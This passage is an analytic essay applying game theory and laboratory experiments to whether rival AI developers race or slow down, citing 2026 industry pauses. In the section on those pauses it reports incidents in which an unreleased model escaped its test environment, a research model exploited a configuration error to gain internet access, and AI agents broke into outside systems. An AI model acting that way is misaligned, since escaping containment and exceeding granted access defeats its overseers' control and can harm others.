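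When the rate of disaster rises with the distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective" rate, the constant rate that would make racing from the safety threshold equally valuable, and the cut-offs stay the same. More patient firms then find pacing easier to sustain, because the worst risks of a race come later. Faster safety research also favours pacing, as the table shows, because firms that keep to its speed give up less growth. This is the opposite of risk compensation, where safer technology encourages people to race. But in a version where the risk rises in proportion to the distance, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

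Firms that put off pacing may lose the chance. A pause does not make the existing models safe, so the risk continues until safety research has caught up with them. In the example, two tied firms prefer to pause only if catching up would take less than about 1.6 years. If they race from the safety threshold, the catch-up time exceeds this limit after about two and a half years, and they then prefer to keep racing. A company that says it will slow once the evidence is clearer may by then have less to gain from slowing, even if the evidence is as alarming as it feared.

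Firms can also base their behaviour on everything that has happened so far, for example by pacing as long as both have paced and racing forever after any departure. When the risk is low enough for racing to be an equilibrium, this threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. If the risk is low and the firms discount the future heavily enough, they race in every equilibrium. At intermediate risk, they can sometimes earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing, so their most profitable equilibrium need not be the safest. This is possible with the numbers in the example.

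### Progress that rivals cannot yet see

In this model, the rival sees at once when a firm stops pacing. Real companies use new AI models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before a new AI model earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival. By the time the rival reacts, the firm that stopped pacing has built a lead it never has to give back.

Pacing is never an equilibrium at low risk and always one at high risk, whatever the lag. At intermediate risk, it is an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough. In the example, the maximum lag is four and a half years when the disaster rate is 0.14 a year, but only about eight months when the rate is 0.09. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an evaluator such as METR working inside the company. With any lag, however,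 racing is also an equilibrium at every level of risk.

Both firms in the model know the rate of disaster and the position of safety, and neither has a private signal about the danger. The model therefore does not predict whether they will race or pace where both are possible. A global game might narrow this down. Suppose the lag is one year, and each firm chooses once between two plans: race from the start, or pace until it sees its rival racing and then race. If the disaster rate is common knowledge, pacing can be an equilibrium at rates of about 0.095 and above. If each firm instead has its own slightly noisy reading of the rate, even-odds reasoning rules out pacing below about 0.117.

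It would not guarantee pacing above that. The risk depends only on the more capable firm, so slowing while an equal rival races does not reduce it. This is the k = 0 case again, so noise does not eliminate "always race". The elimination from above would need a firm with a lead, because such a firm can reduce the risk by slowing alone until its rival catches up.

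## What happens when developers can see each other slow?

In the basic running example, neither developer sees the other's choice before making its own. Suppose instead that one chooses first and the other sees that choice before deciding. If the danger, r, is between 1.5 and 8, the second developer does best to match the first. The first therefore gets 0 by slowing and 1 − 1.25r by proceeding, which is negative throughout that range. It slows, its rival follows, and the cut-off falls from 2.8 to 1.5. The first developer doesn't have to guess what its rival expects, because the rival responds to what it sees.

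### Reading a rival's slowdown

A visible slowdown is more convincing than a warning because it is a riskier way to bluff. At r = 2, a developer that slows down ends up 1.5 worse off if its rival carries on.

A slowdown also reveals something about the developer's evidence. Suppose the prior is flat, each developer's reading of the danger has a typical error of 1, and the first developer is known to slow only if its reading is above 2. The second developer's reading is 1.2, too low for it to slow even if it were sure the first would. When it sees the first developer slow, it infers that the first developer's reading was above 2. Its estimate of the danger then rises from 1.2 to about 2.04, which is high enough for it to slow too.

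This inference depends on why the first developer slowed. Suppose there was an even chance that an incident unrelated to r, such as a security failure, would have made it slow anyway. The second developer then raises its estimate only to 1.39 and proceeds. Some incidents are themselves evidence of danger. But a company that pauses to repair its security will probably resume afterwards, so its pause is a poor guide to what it will do next.

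### When everyone watches everyone else

The outcome becomes easier to predict when everybody can see a single leader, but *Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006) shows that it can become harder to predict when all the developers watch each other at once. As in the earlier model of repeated attacks, a large crowd decides whether to attack a regime. For AI, attacking would mean joining a slowdown that works only if a certain share of the industry takes part. Each person has a private estimate of the regime's strength, but now also sees a noisy public indicator of how many others are attacking.

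As with a shared prior, there is a single outcome only if the private evidence is precise enough compared with the public evidence. Here, the typical error of the private estimates must be no more than about 2.5 times the square of the typical error of the public evidence. If the public error stays at 0.5, there is a single outcome for any private error up to about 0.63, so making the private evidence more precise can never bring back multiple outcomes.

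However, if the public evidence consists of what other developers do, its error shrinks as private estimates become more accurate. Suppose developers join a slowdown when they estimate that it needs less than half of the industry, and the share it really needs falls from 50 to 40 percent. If private estimates have a typical error of 50 percentage points, the proportion of developers that join rises from 50 to 58 percent. If the typical error is 10 points, it rises to 84 percent. Better-informed developers respond more strongly to the change, so anyone watching them learns more about the share really needed.

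In this version of the model, the public error is proportional to the private error. If the two are equal, there is still one outcome when both are 0.5, but there are several when both are 0.3, because 0.3 is more than 2.5 times the square of 0.3. Each developer has only one best response to any given value of the indicator, but the indicator depends on what they all do. At the same level of danger, many developers may join, which makes the indicator high and encourages joining, or few may join, which makes it low and leads most to stay out.

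Angeletos and Werning find the same effect when people watch a market price instead of each other. Better-informed traders trade more aggressively, so the price reflects their information more accurately. Halving the error in their private information cuts the error in the price to a quarter. Even where only one equilibrium exists, reducing the noise can make the outcome depend more on random movements in the price.

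Angeletos and Werning acknowledge that people cannot respond to what others are doing at the same moment, but they get similar results from a variant in which a late group sees a noisy signal of what an early group did. A more serious limitation is that their result depends on how private evidence becomes public. In one extension, some noise remains in the public signal however good the private evidence gets, and very precise private evidence then produces a single outcome again. Pauses for unrelated reasons could be noise of this kind, which would make it harder for developers to learn from each other but could also preserve a single cut-off.

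A single visible act can have several effects too. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) adds a policy maker, such as a central bank defending its currency, who can take a public step, at some loss to itself, before the crowd decides whether to attack. If the regime is very weak, saving it isn't worth the loss. If it is very strong, the policy maker doesn't need to act. Anyone who sees the step therefore knows that the regime is in between, where its survival depends on what the crowd expects.

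Suppose many developers have already slowed and a sponsor, perhaps the company that proposed the slowdown, wants to keep them from resuming. The strength of the slowdown is the share of these developers that would have to resume to end it. Each developer has a private estimate of this strength, with a typical error of 0.1, and resumes if it thinks the slowdown is more likely than not to collapse. If all the developers ignore the sponsor's gestures, the sponsor makes none, and the slowdown collapses whenever its strength is below 0.5.

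But the developers might all take a gesture that lowers the sponsor's payoff by 0.2 as a reason to stay. The sponsor then makes that gesture when the strength is between 0.20 and 0.37, and the slowdown collapses only below 0.20. Both patterns are equilibria, and a similar equilibrium exists for any reduction up to 0.5. The gesture's effect therefore depends on what the developers expect it to be. This remains true when each developer sees the gesture with a little private noise, provided there are several followers. With a single follower, who has nobody to coordinate with, Angeletos and colleagues find only one outcome as the noise vanishes.

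### *Racing to Ruin*: when rivals see a stop at once

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh work out how far two firms push a dangerous technology when each can see whether the other has stopped. Each firm's technology advances at a constant speed until the firm stops. Fudenberg and Koh assume a firm that stops can never restart, because teams and infrastructure are hard to rebuild. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, at a rate that depends only on the more advanced technology. Once both have stopped, the danger disappears and each keeps earning from what it has built. Both firms know the disaster rate, whereas in a global game each would have only a private reading of it.

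A firm deciding whether to carry on compares the percentage rate at which further progress would raise its profits with the disaster rate. Fudenberg and Koh use this comparison to find a floor and a ceiling for the race. The ceiling is the point at which a firm would stop if it assumed that its equally advanced rival would advance no further. This assumption is too optimistic, because a rival that is still advancing will keep reducing the firm's profits.

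Suppose both firms reach the ceiling. If one stops, the other then actually faces a frozen rival, so it does best to stop immediately. Each firm can work this out in advance, so it knows that stopping will end the race and the danger. If it continued, the best it could hope for would be a rival that stayed frozen, and by then even that is worse than stopping. So no firm goes past the ceiling in any equilibrium. This reasoning is called backward induction, because the firms work out what would happen after a stop before deciding whether to stop. The argument extends to more than two firms, starting from the last one still running.

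The floor is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. In the model, a rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain a firm gets from its own progress, so the last firm still running has at least as much reason to continue as a firm without competition. The two firms wouldn't stop together before the ceiling, because each would gain by running a little longer than the other. Either they both stop at the ceiling, or they stop at different times before it.

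If a unit of time is a year, the disaster rate in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples starts at 0.2 a year and grows by about half each year. A firm one year ahead gets 73 percent of the market. With these values, the floor is at 1.9 years and the ceiling at 3.5. Their formula implies a 44 percent chance of disaster before the floor and a 78 percent chance before the ceiling. If both firms expect one particular firm to stop first, both still run to the ceiling. Perfect visibility therefore guarantees that the race ends, but disaster may strike first. The firms accept this risk because they would lose only their own future profits in a disaster.

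More competition raises the ceiling because it makes a lead more valuable. A higher disaster rate lowers both the floor and the ceiling. The guarantee also depends on stops being permanent. If a firm could restart, its rival would have to consider whether the stop would last. Fudenberg and Koh leave that problem to future work, although the pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 were all temporary.

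### When rivals see a stop late

Suppose that, in the running example at r = 2, a developer notices its rival's slowdown only after a tenth of the period, and then slows too. The developer that slowed first gets −0.3, and the one that followed gets −0.05. If neither slows, each gets −1.5. Each developer would therefore rather slow first than have both race for the whole period, but would prefer to slow second.

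Fudenberg and Koh study this problem by adding a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the delay hides a firm's progress, whereas here it hides a firm's restraint. In their main example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5 a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25. The disaster rate is 1 a year and the discount rate is 0.1. At this level of danger, the firms would stop immediately if they could see each other perfectly. The table gives the value to a firm, in years' worth of its current profits, of stopping first and of stopping only when it sees that its rival has stopped:

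| Average delay before a firm sees a stop | Stop first | Stop second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.07 | 2.31 |
| 2 years | 3.24 | 5.45 |
| 3 months | 7.66 | 8.91 |
| 1 month | 9.06 | 9.60 |

Each firm gets 10 if both stop now and 1.18 if both race forever. When the average delay is more than 15 years, stopping first is worth less than racing forever, so there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. With a shorter delay, the race eventually ends in every equilibrium in this example. But each firm may hold out hoping the other will stop first, which game theorists call a war of attrition.

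Fast news keeps this war short. With an average delay of one month, stopping second is worth only 0.54 more than stopping first. If both firms carry on, each loses value at a rate of about 7.5 a year, or 0.6 a month, so a firm would lose more by holding out for a month than it would gain by stopping second. Fudenberg and Koh prove a general version of this result under some conditions on profits and danger. If news is fast enough, the expected overshoot past the ceiling is at most of the same order as the average delay, so it shrinks towards zero as the delay does. But even a short overshoot can matter. At a disaster rate of 1 a year, one extra month adds an 8 percent chance of disaster.

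### When a rival may never stop

So far, each firm has been sure that its rival would stop once it saw the firm stop. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a rival that might never stop, whatever it sees. They call such a rival "crazy", but a company that did not believe in the danger would behave the same way. In an earlier draft, they used "trust" to mean a firm's confidence that its rival is not crazy.

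Two firms can both stop on an agreed date without waiting for confirmation, or one can stop first and rely on the other to follow. With an agreed date, each firm is tempted to keep racing until it has seen the other stop. A firm that stops first risks that its rival will never stop.

Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. With the profits and disaster rate from the last example, its options are worth:

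| Average delay | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof that the rival stopped | Stop first | Both race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

With a three-year delay before a firm can see its rival slow, waiting for proof is too dangerous, so both firms can stick to an agreed date. Racing forever is also an equilibrium, because neither would stop first. With a one-year delay, a firm does better to wait for proof than to stop on the agreed date. But it still wouldn't stop first, so two willing firms wait for each other forever. With a three-month delay, stopping first is better than racing forever, so some coordination is possible again.

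Faster news can therefore do harm before it does good. At this level of trust, the agreed stop fails once the average delay falls below about 28 months, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only below about 7 months. Between those two delays, disaster is certain in every equilibrium.

For a given delay, Fudenberg and Koh divide trust into three regions. With low trust, every equilibrium is a race to ruin. With intermediate trust, both an immediate stop and endless racing are equilibria. With high trust, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, but two willing firms may still fail to stop. The maximum chance of this is close to 100 percent at the edge of the high-trust region, and doubling the odds that a rival is willing cuts it to a quarter. The intermediate region disappears when the delay is short enough, which in this example means an average of less than about 13 months.

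Firms in the "high trust" region may trust each other little and still race forever. With 8.3 percent trust and a three-month delay, they are just inside the region, and the chance that they race forever could be as high as 56 percent. If each firm thought its rival equally likely to be willing or unwilling, that chance would be at most 10 percent with a three-year delay, 1.5 percent with one year and 0.5 percent with three months. Below about 4.7 percent trust, detection would not help, however fast it was. All these percentages depend on the example's disaster rate, which is so high that even a small chance of a joint stop is worth a lot.

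### The pauses of summer 2026

AI developers had several chances to see each other slow in 2026. In late July, Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said a security breach forced the company to pause training. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Rivals could see that an incident had occurred and that OpenAI said it had then paused, but they could not see its computers. The incident explains the pause even if OpenAI had no private evidence of self-acceleration.

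The next day, the technology columnist Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, wrote that "we're sort of paused?" He compared the situation to a motor race under a yellow flag, when all the drivers slow down behind a safety car, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement. Another difference is that racing drivers can see the cars around them, whereas someone watching AI companies sees announcements and new models. A quiet few weeks might mean that the companies are holding back, or only that they have nothing ready to release.

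On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed a partial pause of its own. The order of the announcements doesn't show that one pause caused the other, because a company may decide to pause some time before disclosing it. The two companies may also have had similar reasons. AI agents from both had behaved in unexpected ways, including breaking into outside systems, according to the Chinese edition of a UA.News explainer, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. If similar systems fail in similar ways, companies may pause at about the same time without reacting to each other.

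### From Amodei's essay to the September pause

The exchange that followed Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September was much easier to see. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The leaders were plainly responding to the essay, but only with statements. Four days later, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) described putting the agreement into practice as the harder part.

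Such an exchange can bring a group close to common knowledge that everyone says they want to slow. In the coordination band, the group could then slow down together, or everyone could wait for somebody else to begin. Leaders may also support caution publicly because they see it as good publicity. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that eleven weeks after the essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. The labs had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September.

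OpenAI paused again on about 20 September, eight days after the essay. Its stated reason was another incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, although the timing might suggest a response to Amodei. The company stopped training its most capable models, tightened its security and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

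OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed training until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For 22 days after the restart, twice as long as the pause itself, a rival that relied on public statements would have thought OpenAI was still paused. If that rival had slowed in response, it could have been slowing alone for those three weeks without knowing it. *Racing to Ruin* excludes this problem by making every stop permanent.

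A 22-day delay is short in Fudenberg and Koh's example. If firms learned of stops that quickly, the high-trust region would begin at about 5.1 percent trust, only slightly above the 4.7 percent needed with instant news. In that example, announcing stops even faster would help far less than making firms more confident that rivals would follow. The October announcement did little to build confidence on a separate question, whether a rival would stay stopped.

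### Anthropic's delay in November

The clearest case of a developer slowing without an incident came on 30 November, when Amodei published a second essay. He said Anthropic would wait until January to start pre-training its next flagship model, which it had planned to start in November, a delay of six weeks or more, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model develops its basic abilities. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. The company had set a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it could yet meet. It had already moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

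This told rivals more than OpenAI's pauses had. They learned what Anthropic was delaying and for how long, and that it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. But they had to trust the company's account. Amodei also acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for part of the delay, so the most visible part of Anthropic's work was slowing more than the rest.

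The delay could have motives other than evidence of danger. Axios had reported shortly before that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. A company might slow to keep such employees. It might also slow to save money. Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor argues that each gain in capability is becoming much more expensive and that a slowdown would benefit the labs. Critics also suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that would burden its competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture" because startups, unlike large companies, could not afford to comply.

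Other companies again responded with statements. A few hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and said companies could raise the limit as their safeguards improved. The same day, Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips used to train AI, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down. UA.News's account, published three days later, mentioned no matching delay by a rival, but a company that did follow might not announce it for weeks.

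The market's reaction gives a little evidence about the lone-slowdown loss, L. Anthropic's shares, listed on 19 November, rose 16 percent on the day of the essay. They should have fallen if investors thought a six-week delay would make the company lose its place in the race. But a broker also recommended the shares that day and an index provider added them to its indices, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. Six weeks may also be too short to test L. Yahoo Finance noted that the effects of a pause lasting beyond January might not appear until the second half of 2027.

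Some of the proposals made that day could help developers see more clearly what the others are doing. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside each company with the same access as an employee. OpenAI promised to regularly publish its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If every company did so, an unexpected improvement could reveal that a developer claiming to slow down had not. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

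According to UA.News, OpenAI has also asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, because competitors that agree to slow down might be forming a cartel. That concern applies most directly to firms that agree to stop on the same date. A firm that stops publicly and lets its rivals decide for themselves needs no agreement, but it has to trust that they will follow.

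## Do people behave as the theory predicts?

The pauses of 2026 are a poor test of the theory, because outsiders know neither what evidence each company had nor what it stood to lose. In a laboratory, economists set the payoffs, decide what each person sees and repeat the game enough times to see a pattern. The participants are mostly students or online volunteers playing for small sums, so the results are better evidence of how people approach such a game than of what a company would do.

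### Fifteen students and a currency attack

In *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) had students play a version of Morris and Shin's currency-attack game. An earlier version of the paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), covers 25 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona, each with 15 participants.

Each student chose between a safe action, which earned a fixed 20 or 50 points, and a risky action, which earned Y points if enough of the 15 students chose it and nothing otherwise. The computer drew Y at random between 10 and 90. A higher Y made success more valuable and easier to achieve. In most sessions, success required all 15 students at Y = 20, 8 at Y = 50 and 3 at Y = 70. For AI developers, the risky action would be joining a slowdown, and Y would be the harm that a successful slowdown prevents.

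In 13 sessions, every student saw Y. In the other 12, each student saw only a private reading of Y that could be off by up to 10 points. The students played 16 rounds of ten choices each, and after every round they learned the true Y and how many people had taken the risky action.

Nearly all participants used thresholds. Among students who had not played before, 92 percent of strategies took the risky action above some threshold and the safe action below it, and included no choice that was bound to be a mistake. About 11 of the 15 followed such a rule in the first round, and at least 13 did so in the last four rounds. Using a threshold doesn't require long chains of reasoning, because it is also the best reply to people who choose at random.

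Where the students put their cut-offs is less favourable to the theory. The table gives averages for inexperienced students in the sessions just described:

| Cut-off for taking the risky action | Safe action pays 20 | Safe action pays 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the whole group | 20 | 50 |
| Predicted with private readings | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Observed with private readings | 42.0 | 57.0 |
| Predicted with nearly exact readings | 44 | 64 |
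| Observed when everyone saw Y | 37.8 | 52.6 |

With private readings, the prediction was almost exactly right when the safe action paid 20 but 9 points too high when it paid 50. In the second case, the students were much closer to what was best for the group.

The difference may be due to how many people had to take the risky action for it to succeed. Just above Y = 50, about half the group was enough, while just above Y = 20 everyone had to take it. In Heinemann and colleagues' experiments, no group settled on an outcome that required more than 12 of its 15 members. This is discouraging for an AI slowdown, because in the running example most of the danger remains if even one developer carries on.

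Public information helped the students coordinate. The level of Y above which the risky action succeeded was about 2.5 points lower than with private readings. Public information also did not make the outcome erratic, even though several equilibria exist when everyone knows Y. The range in which the risky action sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed averaged 2.6 points wide with public information and 3.7 with private readings, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

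When everyone saw Y, the students behaved roughly as if each thought every other student had a two-thirds chance of taking the risky action. That is more optimistic than the even-odds reasoning of a global game. If two developers in the running example each gave the other a two-thirds chance of slowing, their cut-off would be about 2.2 instead of 2.8. However, Heinemann and colleagues got the two-thirds figure by fitting their own data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

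A group's history also mattered. When the safe payoff was 20, groups that had begun with a safe payoff of 50 had cut-offs about 5 points lower than groups that had begun with 20. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that members of the groups that began with 50 trusted one another more because of their early success, which needed fewer people. By this reasoning, developers might do well to start with a joint step that can succeed without everyone.

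### Learning the answer instead of working it out

In *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games*, Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007) studied how people reach the predicted outcome. They ran 11 sessions of 16 students, who played 50 rounds with randomly changing partners. A safe action paid 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90 with equal probability. A risky action paid 80 if both partners took it and nothing otherwise.

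At X = 90, the safe action is better whatever the partner does. If each player has only a noisy private reading of X, the elimination argument then rules out the risky action at every lower reading in four steps. The players should therefore always choose the safe action, even at X = 50, where each would earn 30 more if both took the risk.

With private readings, this was the most common outcome after 50 rounds. But the students' choices and written comments suggest that they learned from their partners' behaviour rather than by following the four steps. In earlier trials of 15 rounds, behaviour had not settled.

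Cabrales and colleagues tested the learning explanation by shrinking the rewards. In a second game, a player needed exactly as much confidence in their partner as before, but choosing wrongly lost only 40 percent as much at the lowest payoffs. The theory gives the same prediction for both games. In the second one, however, some groups had still not reached the predicted outcome after 50 rounds. These are the shares of students who took the risky action at the lowest payoff or reading, over all rounds:

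| | Private readings | Everyone knows the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Main game | 33% | 62% |
| Game with smaller losses from mistakes | 73% | 71% |

Private noise appears to have made people more cautious in the main game but not in the other. Cabrales and colleagues consider the results with and without noise similar enough overall to conclude that risk dominance itself is an important part of the explanation. The running example's cut-off of 2.8 rests on the same even-odds comparison as risk dominance, so it may be a reasonable guide even for people who never go through the elimination. But it may describe people's choices better once they have experience than when they first play.

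### More accurate readings and more trust

In theory, players with very accurate private readings should end up at the risk-dominant threshold. Szkup and Trevino (2020) found quite different behavior in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*.

In one experiment, two players each chose whether to pay for a risky action that normally succeeded only if both took it. Their readings of what success was worth had a typical error of 0, 1, 10 or 20, and each participant played with only one of these error levels. With the payoffs used, the theory predicted that greater accuracy would raise the threshold for taking the risky action, until players took it only when success was worth at least twice what they paid. Instead, greater accuracy lowered the threshold. With the most accurate readings, people came close to the efficient outcome, in which both take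 the risky action whenever they would gain by doing so together.

To find out why, Szkup and Trevino also asked people what they believed. On average, people estimated the state of the world well, especially when their readings were fairly accurate. But they were too optimistic about their partner's willingness to join when readings were accurate, and too pessimistic when readings were noisy. Their uncertainty about the state of the world seems to have carried over into their beliefs about what their partner would do.

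If developers reacted the same way, better tests of self-acceleration could lower the cut-off from 2.8 towards 1.5, the level at which joint slowing first becomes an equilibrium. Poor tests would raise it, and the wide range in METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration suggests that today's tests are poor. The optimism also has to be mutual, or the more trusting developer would slow alone.

Szkup and Trevino stress that their results show the direction of the effect, not how much coordination to expect outside the laboratory. In a separate experiment, *Information acquisition and self-selection in coordination games*, they let people choose how accurate their readings would be. Those who chose more accuracy set lower thresholds than predicted and behaved more consistently. The companies that measure danger most carefully may therefore also be the most willing to risk a joint slowdown. If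 so, their measurements would not be the only cause of that willingness.

### One holdout and an unknown tipping point

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1990) ran the best-known experiment on group size. Each person chose an effort from 1 to 7, and their payoff rose with the lowest effort in the group but fell with their own. Each person earned $1.30 in a round if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but someone who chose 7 while another person chose 1 earned only $0.10.

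Heinemann and colleagues recount that pairs reached the best outcome, but groups of 14 to 16 never did better than the safest one. Suppose each person chooses either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 then earns $0.60 more than choosing 1 if everyone else chooses 7, and $0.60 less otherwise, so it makes sense only if there is at least a 50 percent chance that all the others will choose 7. Someone in a pair needs to be 50 percent sure of one person, while someone in a group of 15 whose members choose independently needs to be 95 percent sure of each of the other 14. With five developers, each would need to be 84 percent sure of each rival.

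The global-games formula for many developers also predicts that larger groups find it harder to slow down. A group of five is much closer in size to a group of two than to a group of fifteen, but these results don't show how quickly coordination gets worse between two and fifteen.

In Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the members of a group had to contribute enough between them to avoid crossing a threshold that would trigger a shared catastrophe. When they knew where the threshold was, they almost always avoided crossing it. Uncertainty about how much damage crossing it would do made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when they were uncertain where the threshold was.

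Suppose each member of a group loses 15 in a catastrophe and gives up 1 for each unit of restraint they provide, and the group is providing 150 units. If preventing the catastrophe takes exactly 150, a member who withholds one unit gains 1 but loses 15. If the amount needed is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, withholding one unit raises the chance of catastrophe by only 1 percentage point, an expected loss of 0.15. Each member therefore provides less restraint when the amount needed is uncertain, although they would all be better off if nobody cut back.

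In this example, restraint survives only if the uncertain range is less than 15 units wide. Barrett and Dannenberg found such a dividing line in a later experiment, published in 2014. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide.

The private readings in the running example are about how much harm a developer would do by proceeding, which is closer to the uncertainty that did little damage in these experiments. But developers also don't know how much self-acceleration is too much. If each can go a little faster without noticeably raising the risk, the coordination problem becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and better trust won't solve it. An agreed red line would help only if crossing it had a consequence that developers could foresee, because they still wouldn't know where the real danger begins.

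### Pairs of people in an AI race

The most direct human test is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). In it, 340 people recruited through Prolific completed a game in which pairs played rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step, while Unsafe moved it forward by 1.5 and earned a higher payoff for that round. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

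The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk, p, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. Both players knew p, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent.

Suppose the players could choose only between always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe. Over the expected nine rounds, one player's average payoffs would be:

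| Own strategy | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

It is an equilibrium for both players to choose Safe if p is at least 0.515, and for both to choose Unsafe if p is at most 0.921. Between these values both equilibria exist, so the players have a coordination problem like the one in the running example. Under the even-odds test, players should switch from Unsafe to Safe at a risk of about 66 percent, so they should choose Unsafe at 60 percent and Safe at 90 percent.

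People instead chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that they would choose it less often when the risk was higher. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, a condition the researchers added later, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. Their general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict their choices in the race.

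Real players could change their action from round to round, so this result does not clearly show that the even-odds test fails. Against a rival that always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins by half a step. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that move carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback. Always playing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium when players can change actions between rounds.

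Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to their rival. When a player had chosen Safe in the last round, a rival's Unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that the player would switch to Unsafe. But in the type of analysis they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more aggressive than others throughout, the odds rose by only about a third, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

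The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next, but the difference was significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were behind were less likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these analyses were exploratory and do not establish causes.

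The game also omits the shared danger central to the AI problem. A setback harms only the winner, so players never suffer from the risks their rivals take. The experiment is therefore evidence about the temptation to take the lead and the fear of losing it, but not about how people would act if either company could ruin both.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, who include both researchers behind the human experiment, had language models play the same game. They compared 420 sequences of play from seven models with the 340 human ones. Over the first five rounds, the average share of Unsafe choices was:

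| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, but similar averages can come from very different behaviour. A program that grouped similar sequences of play found eleven patterns. All eleven occurred among the humans, while the two Claude models' play fell almost entirely into two, both of which began with mutual Safe play. People mostly reacted to their rival's last move, whereas some models reacted more to the stated risk or to who was ahead.

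It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly identified the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. In another test, its behaviour depended on which letter stood for Safe. This model was not among the seven compared, so the larger models may have understood more.

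In races with three to five players, the result also depended on how the instructions described the company's executive. With no such description, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. When the instructions described a strong appetite for risk, it chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading. Someone simulating an AI race with these models could therefore find that falling behind causes recklessness, or that leading does, depending on a sentence in the instructions.

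### What carries over to a handful of companies

Laboratory experiments support the theory's predictions about what raises or lowers a threshold better than they support its exact numbers. Heinemann and colleagues rejected the predicted thresholds, but the students' thresholds did move as predicted, rising when the safe action paid more and falling when success needed fewer people. The claim that a larger loss from slowing alone makes developers slow later is therefore better supported than the figure of 2.8.

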